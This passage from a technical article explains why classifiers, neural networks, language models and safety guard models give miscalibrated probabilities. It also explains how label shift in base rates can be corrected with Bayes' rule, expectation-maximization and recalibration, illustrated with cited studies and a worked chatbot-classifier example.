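| AdaBoost with the formula reversed | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

Both remedies helped the stumps and harmed the full trees. Full trees can completely separate the positives from the negatives in the training sample, which stumps are usually too simple to do, so F keeps growing and the converted probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. Training on a proper score did not prevent this, because it minimized the score on the training sample and not on the population. The full trees still ranked cases well. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted an increasing S-shaped curve, which can't improve the order, to the vote shares on separate cases, the loss of the full trees fell to 0.380.

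Random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, are miscalibrated for another reason. If a case has a true probability of 0, the average is 0 only if every tree predicts 0, so any tree's error raises it. Errors likewise lower the average for a case with a true probability of 1. In the 2005 comparison, random forests showed a mild version of boosting's S-shape on five of the eight problems. Logistic regression and the neural networks of the time were well calibrated without any correction.

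### Naive Bayes and repeated evidence

Naive Bayes errs in the opposite direction. It treats features as independent of one another among positive cases and among negative cases, so it multiplies their likelihood ratios together. A feature's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the observed value is among positives than among negatives.

In the chatbot example, 60% of positives and 10% of negatives fall into the high band, a likelihood ratio of 6. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the odds are 6 to 1 and the probability is 0.86. A second classifier that always assigns the same band as the first would add no information, but naive Bayes would still multiply 6 by 6 and get odds of 36 to 1.

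| Band | Correct probability | Naive Bayes with one duplicate | With four duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

Each duplicate adds the original logit once more. The bands keep their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.825 however many duplicates there are.

Real features overlap only partly, and some overlap more than others. Naive Bayes then gives the overlapping ones too much weight relative to the rest, which can also damage the order, though exaggerated probabilities are still the typical problem. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that naive Bayes pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and the documentation of the scikit-learn software library shows the same effect on artificial data in which two features are mixtures of others. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian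 Classifiers* reports that grouping the scores into bins and replacing each score with the observed frequency in its bin significantly improved the probabilities on a large contest dataset.

### Neural networks that go on raising their confidence

A neural network for a yes-or-no question usually outputs a logit, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. Suppose the network classifies every training case correctly. Doubling all its logits then makes each correct answer more confident, which lowers the training loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite logit size minimizes the loss.

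New cases are different because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose it is right on 90% of new cases and every logit is either 2 or −2. Its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer, is then 0.88, close to its 90% accuracy.

| Size of the logits | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 90% |
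| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |

Training therefore favours the larger logits, although they make the probabilities worse and leave accuracy and AUROC as they were.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues argued that something like this had happened to image classifiers. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network from 2016 at sorting small pictures into 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

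They also tracked the larger network during training. After a scheduled cut in the learning rate, both the error rate and the log loss on test images fell. The log loss then began to rise, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They write that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities."

Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training), or reduced weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will use too little for the best calibration. The researchers say they can't claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration. Dividing all the logits by a single constant (temperature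 scaling) removed much of the calibration error on most datasets.

Larger and more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated, though many people drew that conclusion from this work. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, notably those that did not use convolutions, the core operation in the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Calibration still tended to worsen with model size, but less than in earlier generations. Size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, and Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture matters a lot. Training still favors larger logits in any network that can fit its training cases perfectly, but how much a given network enlarges them has to be measured.

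### Five models for the same patients

The deep vein thrombosis study, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (January 2026), compares several learning methods on one set of patients. It pooled eight earlier diagnostic studies of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms. Ultrasound found a thrombosis in 1,146 of them, or 19%. Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, a blood test for D-dimer, active cancer, an earlier thrombosis, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.

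The researchers tuned the models for AUROC and then applied them to the same 6,087 patients, so there was no shift of any kind. The last two columns below use a threshold of 2%, which the researchers set low because a missed thrombosis can be fatal. Sensitivity is the share of positives at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of negatives below it.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration, as reported | Sensitivity | Specificity |
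|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | Good | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.84 | High risks slightly too low | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | Good | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | Too low in parts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | Too high in parts | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A doctor using the 2% threshold with ridge regression or the support vector machine would not rule out thrombosis in any patient, because both models put every patient's risk above 2%. With the random forest, the same doctor would miss about a fifth of the thromboses. Estimates for the same patient also differed between models. One patient's estimated risk was 36% with logistic regression, 37% with the neural network and 3% with the random forest.

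The neural network got a good grade, but its sensitivity and specificity imply that it put about 3,900 patients below 2% and that about 5% of them had a thrombosis. If the probabilities were calibrated, that share could hardly be above 2%. An error of three percentage points is almost invisible on a calibration plot that runs from 0 to 1, but at this threshold it determines who gets treated.

The results also show that the same method can err in different directions. The random forest's scores covered the whole range and most were close to 0, whereas the forests Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested avoided the extremes. The software had already passed the support vector machine's output through a second regression to turn it into probabilities, but they were still inaccurate. Because the researchers tested the models on the same data they used to train them, the study provides little evidence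 of how any of them would do on new patients.

### Language models as risk scores

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on census predictions, including the income task described earlier, which had a test set of 160,000 people. The risk scores came from a multiple-choice question and were averaged over the two possible answer orders.

Sixteen of the models formed eight pairs, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

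| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Yi 34B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

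Tuning never lowered AUROC, but it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the eight pairs. The tuned Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.37, as if it had given everyone a score of 1, since 37% of the people were positive. Yet its AUROC was 0.73, so the tiny differences between its scores still ranked people better than chance.

The base models were also miscalibrated, but their scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base model's confidence averaged 0.07 below its accuracy, and the tuned model's averaged 0.22 above it.

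The extreme scores did not reflect better information. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten features per person, starting with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income. Both the base and tuned models were less confident with fewer features, but the standard deviation of the tuned model's scores was between 0.16 and 0.41 across these tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model.

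### Why instruction tuning can push answers to the extremes

Cruz and colleagues did not test what causes this, but the arithmetic of training suggests an explanation. Suppose answer A is correct with probability p, and the model chooses A with probability q. A base model learns by minimizing log loss, and the expected log loss is lowest at q = p. Instruction tuning often includes a stage that rewards good answers instead. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

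pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

This is a straight line in q, so if p is even slightly above ½, the reward is highest at q = 1. Likewise, a student who must answer an exam question would always pick the likelier option.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original. With the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a weight β), the best q satisfies

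logit(q) = logit(q₀) + (2p − 1)/β,

where q₀ is the probability before tuning. Suppose q₀ is 0.5 for every case and β is 0.1. Cases with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 then get 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998. These scores are far too extreme, but they are in the right order, and in this example they rank the cases better than the original model did. With a much larger β, the scores would be too timid instead, so tuning need not cause overconfidence.

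Supervised examples can have a similar effect. Most of their questions have one right answer that follows from the text, so near-certainty is appropriate. A model that learns to be this certain and applies it to a question about a stranger's income will be overconfident. Cruz and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks hide the problem, because an accurate model should be confident on questions with a definite answer.

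Asking for the probability as a number reduced the ECE of eight of the nine tuned models on the income task, with Yi 34B as the exception. GPT-4o mini had the largest relative improvement, with its ECE falling from 0.24 to 0.05 and its AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.83. The lower ECE fits the explanation above, since tuning that makes a model surer of writing "0.70" does not move the number itself towards 1. Most of the losses in AUROC were small, though Gemma 2B fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Some of the loss may come from ties, because the procedure read only two decimal digits. Base models did not benefit consistently.

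### Scores that are all too high or all too low

Census data are a narrow test. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) used 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. It also included tasks that predict features from one another, for a total of 316 tasks. It tested four instruction-tuned models with multiple-choice prompts and no labelled examples.

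Across the 31 main tasks, GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, while Llama 3.1 8B had a median AUROC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17. AUROC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others. Performance on one task was a poor predictor of performance on another, even within the same dataset. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC.

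Ren and colleagues report a different typical error from Cruz and colleagues. Many of their reliability curves stayed entirely on one side of the diagonal, so the scores for a task were consistently too high or consistently too low. They conclude that the models often identify the features that matter but misjudge how common the outcome is. This is plausible, because a model without labelled examples has no direct way to learn the base rate. The two findings are compatible, and the Gemma models in the census study gave nearly everyone high scores, which looks like an extreme case of Ren's pattern.

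The scores were still useful for deciding which predictions to trust. On many tasks, predictions closer to 0 or 1 were more often correct, even when the scores were badly miscalibrated. This pattern was strongest on tasks where the model ranked cases well. These models are about as old as those in the census study. Neither study let its models reason before answering, which is another reason not to apply the error rates to current systems.

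### Guard models with confident errors

A guard model is a classifier that checks a chatbot's requests or responses for unsafe content, much like the classifier in the running example. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five. AUPRC and F1 (which combines precision and recall at a cut-off of 0.5) are averages over six benchmarks with safe and unsafe examples. The averages for ECE and log loss also include a seventh benchmark, made up of harmless requests that look dangerous.

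| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked examples best of the 13 models but had a higher calibration error than Llama Guard 3, which ranked them much less well. Lek and colleagues also counted errors made with more than 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more of them than LLaDA-Guard. Compared with a model that always outputs 0.50, Llama Guard 4 has a worse log loss (above 0.69) but a much better Brier score (0.127 versus 0.25). The likely cause is a limited number of mistakes made with near-total confidence, since log loss sets no upper limit on the penalty for each mistake.

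Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which trains a guard to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". A guard can do well at this by reacting to a few telltale phrases. When the researchers revealed prompts a tenth at a time, existing guards' risk scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. In another test, they paired the same safe response with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and told the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe request, Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39, and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10.

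LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe, and bases its score on the ratio. Lek and colleagues, who were evaluating their own model, tested whether this helps by also having the same network predict the single word, which lowered both AUPRC and F1. But they left that version out of their calibration results, so those results don't establish that the new objective improved the probabilities.

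Training does not explain all of the error. The same model, Qwen3Guard 8B, had an ECE of 0.03 on one benchmark of chatbot responses and 0.27 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The benchmarks differ in their content, their definitions of "unsafe", and the share of examples that are unsafe.

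## How a change in the base rate shifts every probability

The share of positives often differs between the cases developers test a score on and the cases people use it on. A disease becomes more common during an outbreak, and a test set for a safety classifier may contain far more forbidden requests than real traffic. If only this share changes, and the cases within each class look the same as before, statisticians call the change label shift. Label shift doesn't affect how well the score ranks cases, but it makes the stated probabilities wrong. A single formula can correct them.

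### Bayes' rule in odds

Let b be the base rate and s the score of a case. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each outcome once the score is known:

P(positive | s) = b × P(s | positive) / P(s)

P(negative | s) = (1 − b) × P(s | negative) / P(s)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(s) and leaves the odds:

posterior odds = b/(1 − b) × P(s | positive)/P(s | negative)

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how scores are spread among positives and among negatives. Label shift changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so when the base rate moves from b to b′, the correct logit of every case moves by the same amount:

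logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(b′) − logit(b)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction for any number of classes. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

AUROC does not change, because it doesn't depend on how many positives and negatives there are. The correction doesn't change it either, since adding a constant to every logit keeps the cases in the same order.

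*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that routes customer messages automatically, but passes a message to a human if the model is less than 90% confident. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. If the only question is whether a message is a complaint, this change multiplies the odds of a complaint by six. A message with a stated complaint probability of 0.60 now has a true probability of 0.90, so the bank sends it to a human unnecessarily. A message with a stated probability of 0.10 now has a true probability of 0.40. The bank still routes it automatically, because the model is 90% confident that it is not a complaint, but for such messages the model will be wrong four times in ten.

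### From a base rate of 50% to 1%

The chatbot classifier gave calibrated probabilities of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86 when half of the requests were positive. Suppose the operator now uses it on real traffic, where 1% are positive. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so every logit should fall by 4.6. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative, and each class falls into the bands in the same proportions as before.

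| Band | Positives | Negatives | Old probability | True probability | Positives predicted by the old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5,940 | 14% | 0.17% | 850 |
| Medium | 30 | 2,970 | 50% | 1.0% | 1,500 |
| High | 60 | 990 | 86% | 5.7% | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | | | 3,250 |

The old score predicts 3,250 positives where there are 100, but its AUROC is still 0.825. In this example, the average squared error is 0.161 for both positives and negatives, so the Brier score also stays at 0.161 whatever the base rate. A developer who tracked the Brier score would therefore see nothing wrong unless they compared it with the 0.0099 for a constant forecast of the base rate.

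At the operator's 20% threshold, the old probabilities still lead to blocking the medium and high bands. That catches 90 positives and wrongly blocks 3,960 requests, so the net benefit is

0.009 − 0.25 × 0.396 = −0.09.

Blocking nothing has a net benefit of 0. In the cost units used earlier, using the old score costs the operator 4,000, while switching the classifier off would cost 400.

With the corrected probabilities, no band reaches 20%, so the operator blocks nothing. This is the right decision, but it means the classifier has no value for automatic blocking at that threshold. Blocking the high band is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 16.5 times as bad as a wrongful block, since the band contains 16.5 negatives for every positive. The ranking still helps reviewers, because 100 requests from the high band can be expected to contain about six positives (down from 86 at the old base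 rate), compared with one in a random sample of 100.

The operator could also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. True odds of 1 to 4 correspond to old odds of 99 to 4, so a 20% threshold on the corrected probabilities is the same as a 96% threshold on the old ones.

### Correcting a score that was already miscalibrated

The formula assumes that the old probabilities were right for the old population. If they weren't, the shifted probabilities will be wrong too. For example, the naive Bayes classifier that counted the same evidence twice gave the bands 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. After the correction for a 1% base rate, its high band gets 27% instead of the correct 5.7%. Because 27% is above the 20% threshold, the operator blocks the band, which costs 1,150 instead of 400. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) gives the same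 warning about correcting label shift by adjusting only a constant.

A developer who still has labelled cases can correct both faults at once by reweighting the cases. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts binned recalibration in this way. If the base rate changes from b to b′, each positive gets the weight b′/b and each negative (1 − b′)/(1 − b), and the developer then computes the weighted share of positives in each bin. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, each positive counts as 0.02 of a case and each negative as 1.98. The 3,000 positives and 500 negatives in the high band become 60 and 990, which gives a probability of 5.7% regardless of what the classifier had assigned to the band. The old data must include some cases of every class, because reweighting can't replace a missing class.

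A small balanced test set makes the result imprecise. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, about 10 negatives fall into the high band, and chance could easily make that 7 or 13. At a 1% base rate, the estimated probability for the band would be 8.0% with 7 negatives and 4.5% with 13.

### Training on artificially balanced classes

Developers often create a label shift on purpose. When positives are rare, they may discard most negatives to save computation, or duplicate positives because some learning methods neglect a rare class. Flores and colleagues note that developers deliberately train many medical scores on more balanced classes than doctors will see. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease.

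A model trained on such a sample learns probabilities for the sample. If the developer kept a fraction r₊ of the positives and r₋ of the negatives, the correction is

true odds = stated odds × r₋/r₊.

Suppose the chatbot's developer started with real traffic and kept all the positives but only one in 99 negatives. Half the training set would then be positive, and the model would learn probabilities of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. Dividing their odds by 99 would restore the true probabilities.

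Class weights have the same effect without removing any data. If each positive counts k times in the log loss, the expected loss for a case with true probability p and stated probability q is

−k p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q/(1 − q) = k × p/(1 − p). The stated odds are k times too high, and dividing them by k corrects them. In all these cases the sampling must depend only on the class. If the developer kept the negatives that looked most like positives, the likelihood ratios would change too, and no constant would put them right.

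Rebalancing is appropriate when the deployment population is balanced. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) mention the winning entry in a 2017 competition to identify species in photographs. The training photographs were spread very unevenly across species and the test photographs fairly evenly, so the winners used a balanced subset for the last stage of training. But a developer who matches the training sample to the deployment population has to retrain whenever the base rate changes, while the formula needs only the new base rate.

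### Estimating an unknown base rate by counting

Often nobody knows the new base rate, because the new cases have no labels. Their scores still contain some information about it. In the chatbot example, 60% of positives and 10% of negatives fall into the high band, so the share of all requests in the high band is

h = 0.6b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.5b.

Solving for b gives b = (h − 0.1)/0.5. If 10.5% of the new requests fall into the high band (h = 0.105), the base rate b is 1%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for items of each true class. Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard method at the time of their paper.

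The estimate is unreliable because it depends entirely on a difference of half a percentage point in h. With 1,000 unlabelled requests, h has a standard error of about 0.01. Dividing by 0.5 doubles it, so the estimated base rate has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the rate itself. In more than a quarter of such samples, fewer than 100 requests will fall into the high band, and the estimate will be negative.

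Sipka and colleagues found that negative estimates are common in practice. Earlier researchers had discarded them or replaced them with zero, but Sipka and colleagues instead choose the non-negative base rates that make the observed counts most likely. This always gives a possible answer, but it can't make up for information missing from the sample. An estimate of exactly zero would also make every corrected probability zero.

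Counting more requests reduces the random error, but it doesn't correct an error in the 60% and 10% rates. Suppose 11% of negatives fall into the high band instead of 10%. At a true base rate of 1%, h would be 11.5% and the estimated base rate would be 3%.

Labels make the estimate of the base rate much more precise. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of the base rate is 0.003. Getting the same precision without labels would take about 38,000 requests, even if the 60% and 10% were known exactly.

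How precisely the operator needs to know the base rate depends on the decision. At the 20% threshold, blocking the high band is right if the base rate is above 4%, blocking the medium band too is right if it is above 20%, and blocking everything is right if it is above 60%. The operator therefore only needs to know whether the rate is below 4%. If the true rate is 1%, the operator can't reliably tell this from a count of 1,000 unlabelled requests, but almost certainly can from 1,000 labelled ones, which would include about 10 positives rather than the 40 expected at a 4% rate.

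### Expectation-maximization

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses every score instead of counting predicted classes. It applies expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical procedure, and needs the old base rate and the classifier's probabilities for the new, unlabelled cases.

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess at the new one.
2. Correct each case's probability with the formula above, as if the current guess were the new base rate.
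3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose 59.5% of the unlabelled requests fall into the low band, 30% into the medium band and 10.5% into the high band, exactly as expected at a 1% base rate. The first guess at the base rate is 50%, so the first round leaves the probabilities at 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. Their average across all requests is 32.5%, below 50% because so many requests are in the low band. With 32.5% as the base rate, the probabilities fall to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.74, and their average falls to 22%.

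| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated base rate | 50% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The guess keeps falling towards 1%, the point at which the corrected probabilities also average 1%. It falls slowly here because the bands overlap so much, whereas Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their main simulation. Anyone who stops early will overestimate the rate.

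Each round of EM makes the observed scores at least as likely under the estimated base rate as they were before. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the best one. Saerens and colleagues had earlier warned that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum. EM never produces a negative rate, but in the chatbot example it is hardly more precise than counting, and its standard error with 1,000 requests is still about 0.019.

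Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to 1,000-case test sets with different base rates. The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true rate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
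| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods estimated base rates too close to 50%. For the confusion matrix, one likely reason is that the researchers counted the network's errors on its own training cases, where it probably made fewer than on new ones. EM still achieved nearly all the possible gain in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls. But an estimate of 14.7% instead of 10% makes all the corrected odds about 55% too high.

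One test of whether the base rate has changed compares the likelihood of the new scores at the old and estimated rates. In a simulation, it gave a significant result in every repetition where the rate had changed and in none where it hadn't. The test assumes label shift, so other changes in the scores could also produce a significant result.

### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM assumes that each probability exactly reflects the evidence about a case, so if the probabilities are exaggerated, the estimated base rate will be too. Suppose the operator runs EM on the same traffic with the overconfident naive Bayes probabilities, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. About one request in ten is in the high band, and EM counts nearly all of them as positive because the classifier gave them 0.97. EM settles at a base rate of 13%, although the true rate is 1%, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

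Scores that are all too high can do even more damage. Suppose half of the requests are still positive, but the classifier outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Each probability is above the old base rate of 50%, so it counts as evidence for a positive, and EM raises its estimate of the base rate in every round until it reaches 100%.

Alexandari and colleagues propose a partial remedy for this second problem. They set the old base rate to the average stated probability on the old population instead of the actual share of positives. They prove that, given enough data, EM then returns the old rate when nothing has changed, and that no other choice has this property. But the remedy doesn't help with the naive Bayes probabilities, which already average 0.50 on the old population.

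Their main advice is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the old population before running EM. They tested this on image classifiers, using 10,000 images in 100 categories after a severe simulated shift. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old category shares, so lower is better.

| Recalibration before estimating | EM | Best confusion-matrix method |
|---|---|---|
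| None | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Temperature scaling plus a constant for each category | 0.12 | 0.24 |

EM was by far the worse method without recalibration, but the better one with the right kind of recalibration. Temperature scaling alone was not enough because it left the average probability of some categories above or below their actual share. Adding a constant for each category removed most of that bias. EM lost its advantage when the shift was milder, and one of the confusion-matrix methods did slightly better on the same number of images.

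A classifier of diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern. When the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, EM improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points without recalibration and by 3.7 points with the fuller version of recalibration. Each step used 1,500 images.

Sipka and colleagues have since reported that their constrained version of the confusion-matrix method beat EM with recalibration in most of their experiments. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start from the classifier's most confident predictions and update the base rate one case at a time. Their method uses only each case's most likely class, so they argue that it needs a weaker form of calibration than EM does. It outperformed EM on two standard image collections, but it assumes that the confident predictions are nearly all correct and make up most of the data.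 That assumption may be reasonable for clear pictures of digits, but it would fail for the chatbot, where 94% of the requests in the high band are negatives at the new base rate.

### Models with no training base rate

A language model that classifies cases from a prompt has no training set for the task, so there is no old base rate to put into the formula. Iqbal and colleagues instead use the model's average stated probability on unlabelled development cases. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option the user supplies, and simulated changes in the class shares of five datasets.

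EM with this substitute reduced Jev's expected calibration error under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, and had no clear effect on the other three datasets. The error on hate speech was already 28 points before any shift, so most of it remained after EM. Recalibration on labelled cases reduced it much further. EM could not correct some of Jev's errors because the model had given the correct option a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by a ratio still gives zero.

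Iqbal and colleagues conclude that, for the models they tested, a change in class shares mattered less than existing miscalibration. In their simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, EM's estimates got worse as calibration got worse, but they stayed much closer to the truth than uncorrected estimates. Likewise, in the naive Bayes example, 13% is a poor estimate of 1% but a better one than 50%.

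### Known and estimated rates in a controlled test

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when the new rate has to be estimated. They used classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, with a gate that lets a prediction through only if it seems reliable enough. The gate's default cut-off is meant to ensure that at least 90% of the predictions it lets through are correct. Some requests are out of scope: they match none of the intents, so any prediction for them is wrong. The researchers raised the share of these requests from 6.25%, the level in the ordinary evaluation data, to 30% and changed nothing else.

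| Method | Share of passed predictions that were correct | Share of requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off, no correction | 0.753 | not reported |
| Reweighting with the known rates | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighting with estimated rates | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting the calibration data with the true rates brought the gate back above its target, but the gate then let through fewer than half of the requests. With estimated rates, it let through more requests but missed the target. The estimates may have understated the rise in out-of-scope requests, though other errors in the weights could have the same result. Estimating the rates was still much better than keeping the old cut-off. The figures are from five models trained on one dataset, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

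### When the positives themselves change

Everything so far assumes that positives and negatives each look the same as they did before the base rate changed. This assumption is most plausible when the condition causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Even then, a rise in the base rate may bring in different kinds of positives. An outbreak may send people with milder symptoms to the doctor, and a wave of forbidden requests may come from users who have learned to phrase them innocently.

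Suppose 1% of the chatbot's requests are positive, but the positives are better disguised than before, so 40% of them fall into the high band instead of 60%, and 30% fall into the low band instead of 10%. AUROC drops from 0.825 to 0.695. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 4 in the high band and rises from 1/6 to 1/2 in the low band, so their logits have to move in opposite directions relative to the medium band. Adding the same constant to every logit can't make both corrections, even if the operator knows the base rate exactly.

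If the operator doesn't know the base rate, their estimate of it will also be wrong. The three bands now contain 59.7%, 30.0% and 10.3% of all requests. A base rate of 0.6% with undisguised positives would produce the same shares, so counting and EM both return 0.6%, and no other method that uses only the unlabelled scores could distinguish the two situations.

| Band | Corrected probability, using the estimate of 0.6% | True probability |
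|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High | 3.5% | 3.9% |

The largest relative error is in the low band, where positives are five times as common as the corrected score implies. The operator is also least likely to notice it there, because reviewers normally read the requests with the highest scores. To find it, the operator would need labels for a random sample of low-band requests, and a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five positives instead of one.

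The experiments described above can't show how often this happens, because the researchers created their base-rate shifts by resampling labelled data, which guarantees that each class keeps its appearance. Iqbal and colleagues point out that real deployments may also change in other ways. The formula doesn't cover changes in which kinds of cases occur (covariate shift) or in the chance of the event for a given kind of case (concept shift), and label-shift corrections can fail badly when a score moves to a different task.

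## Other differences between test data and deployment

Two populations with the same base rate can contain different mixes of cases. Under covariate shift, the mix changes but the probability of the event for each kind of case stays the same. A model that gives every case its true probability stays calibrated after this shift, but its AUROC can fall substantially.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose half of a population has a true risk of 10%, the other half has a true risk of 90%, and the model predicts these risks correctly. The high-risk half then contains 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with it with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

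If the two halves instead have true risks of 40% and 60%, which the model again predicts correctly, the same calculation gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. In general, if the two risks are p and 1 − p, with p the higher, the AUROC is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

The base rate is 50% and every stated probability is right both times. AUROC falls because the cases are more alike in risk, so they are harder to separate even when their risks are known exactly. The Brier score also worsens, from 0.09 to 0.24, but none of the increase comes from miscalibration.

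The score stays calibrated because every case with a score of 0.60 has a 60% risk, so about 60% of those cases will be positive however many the population contains.

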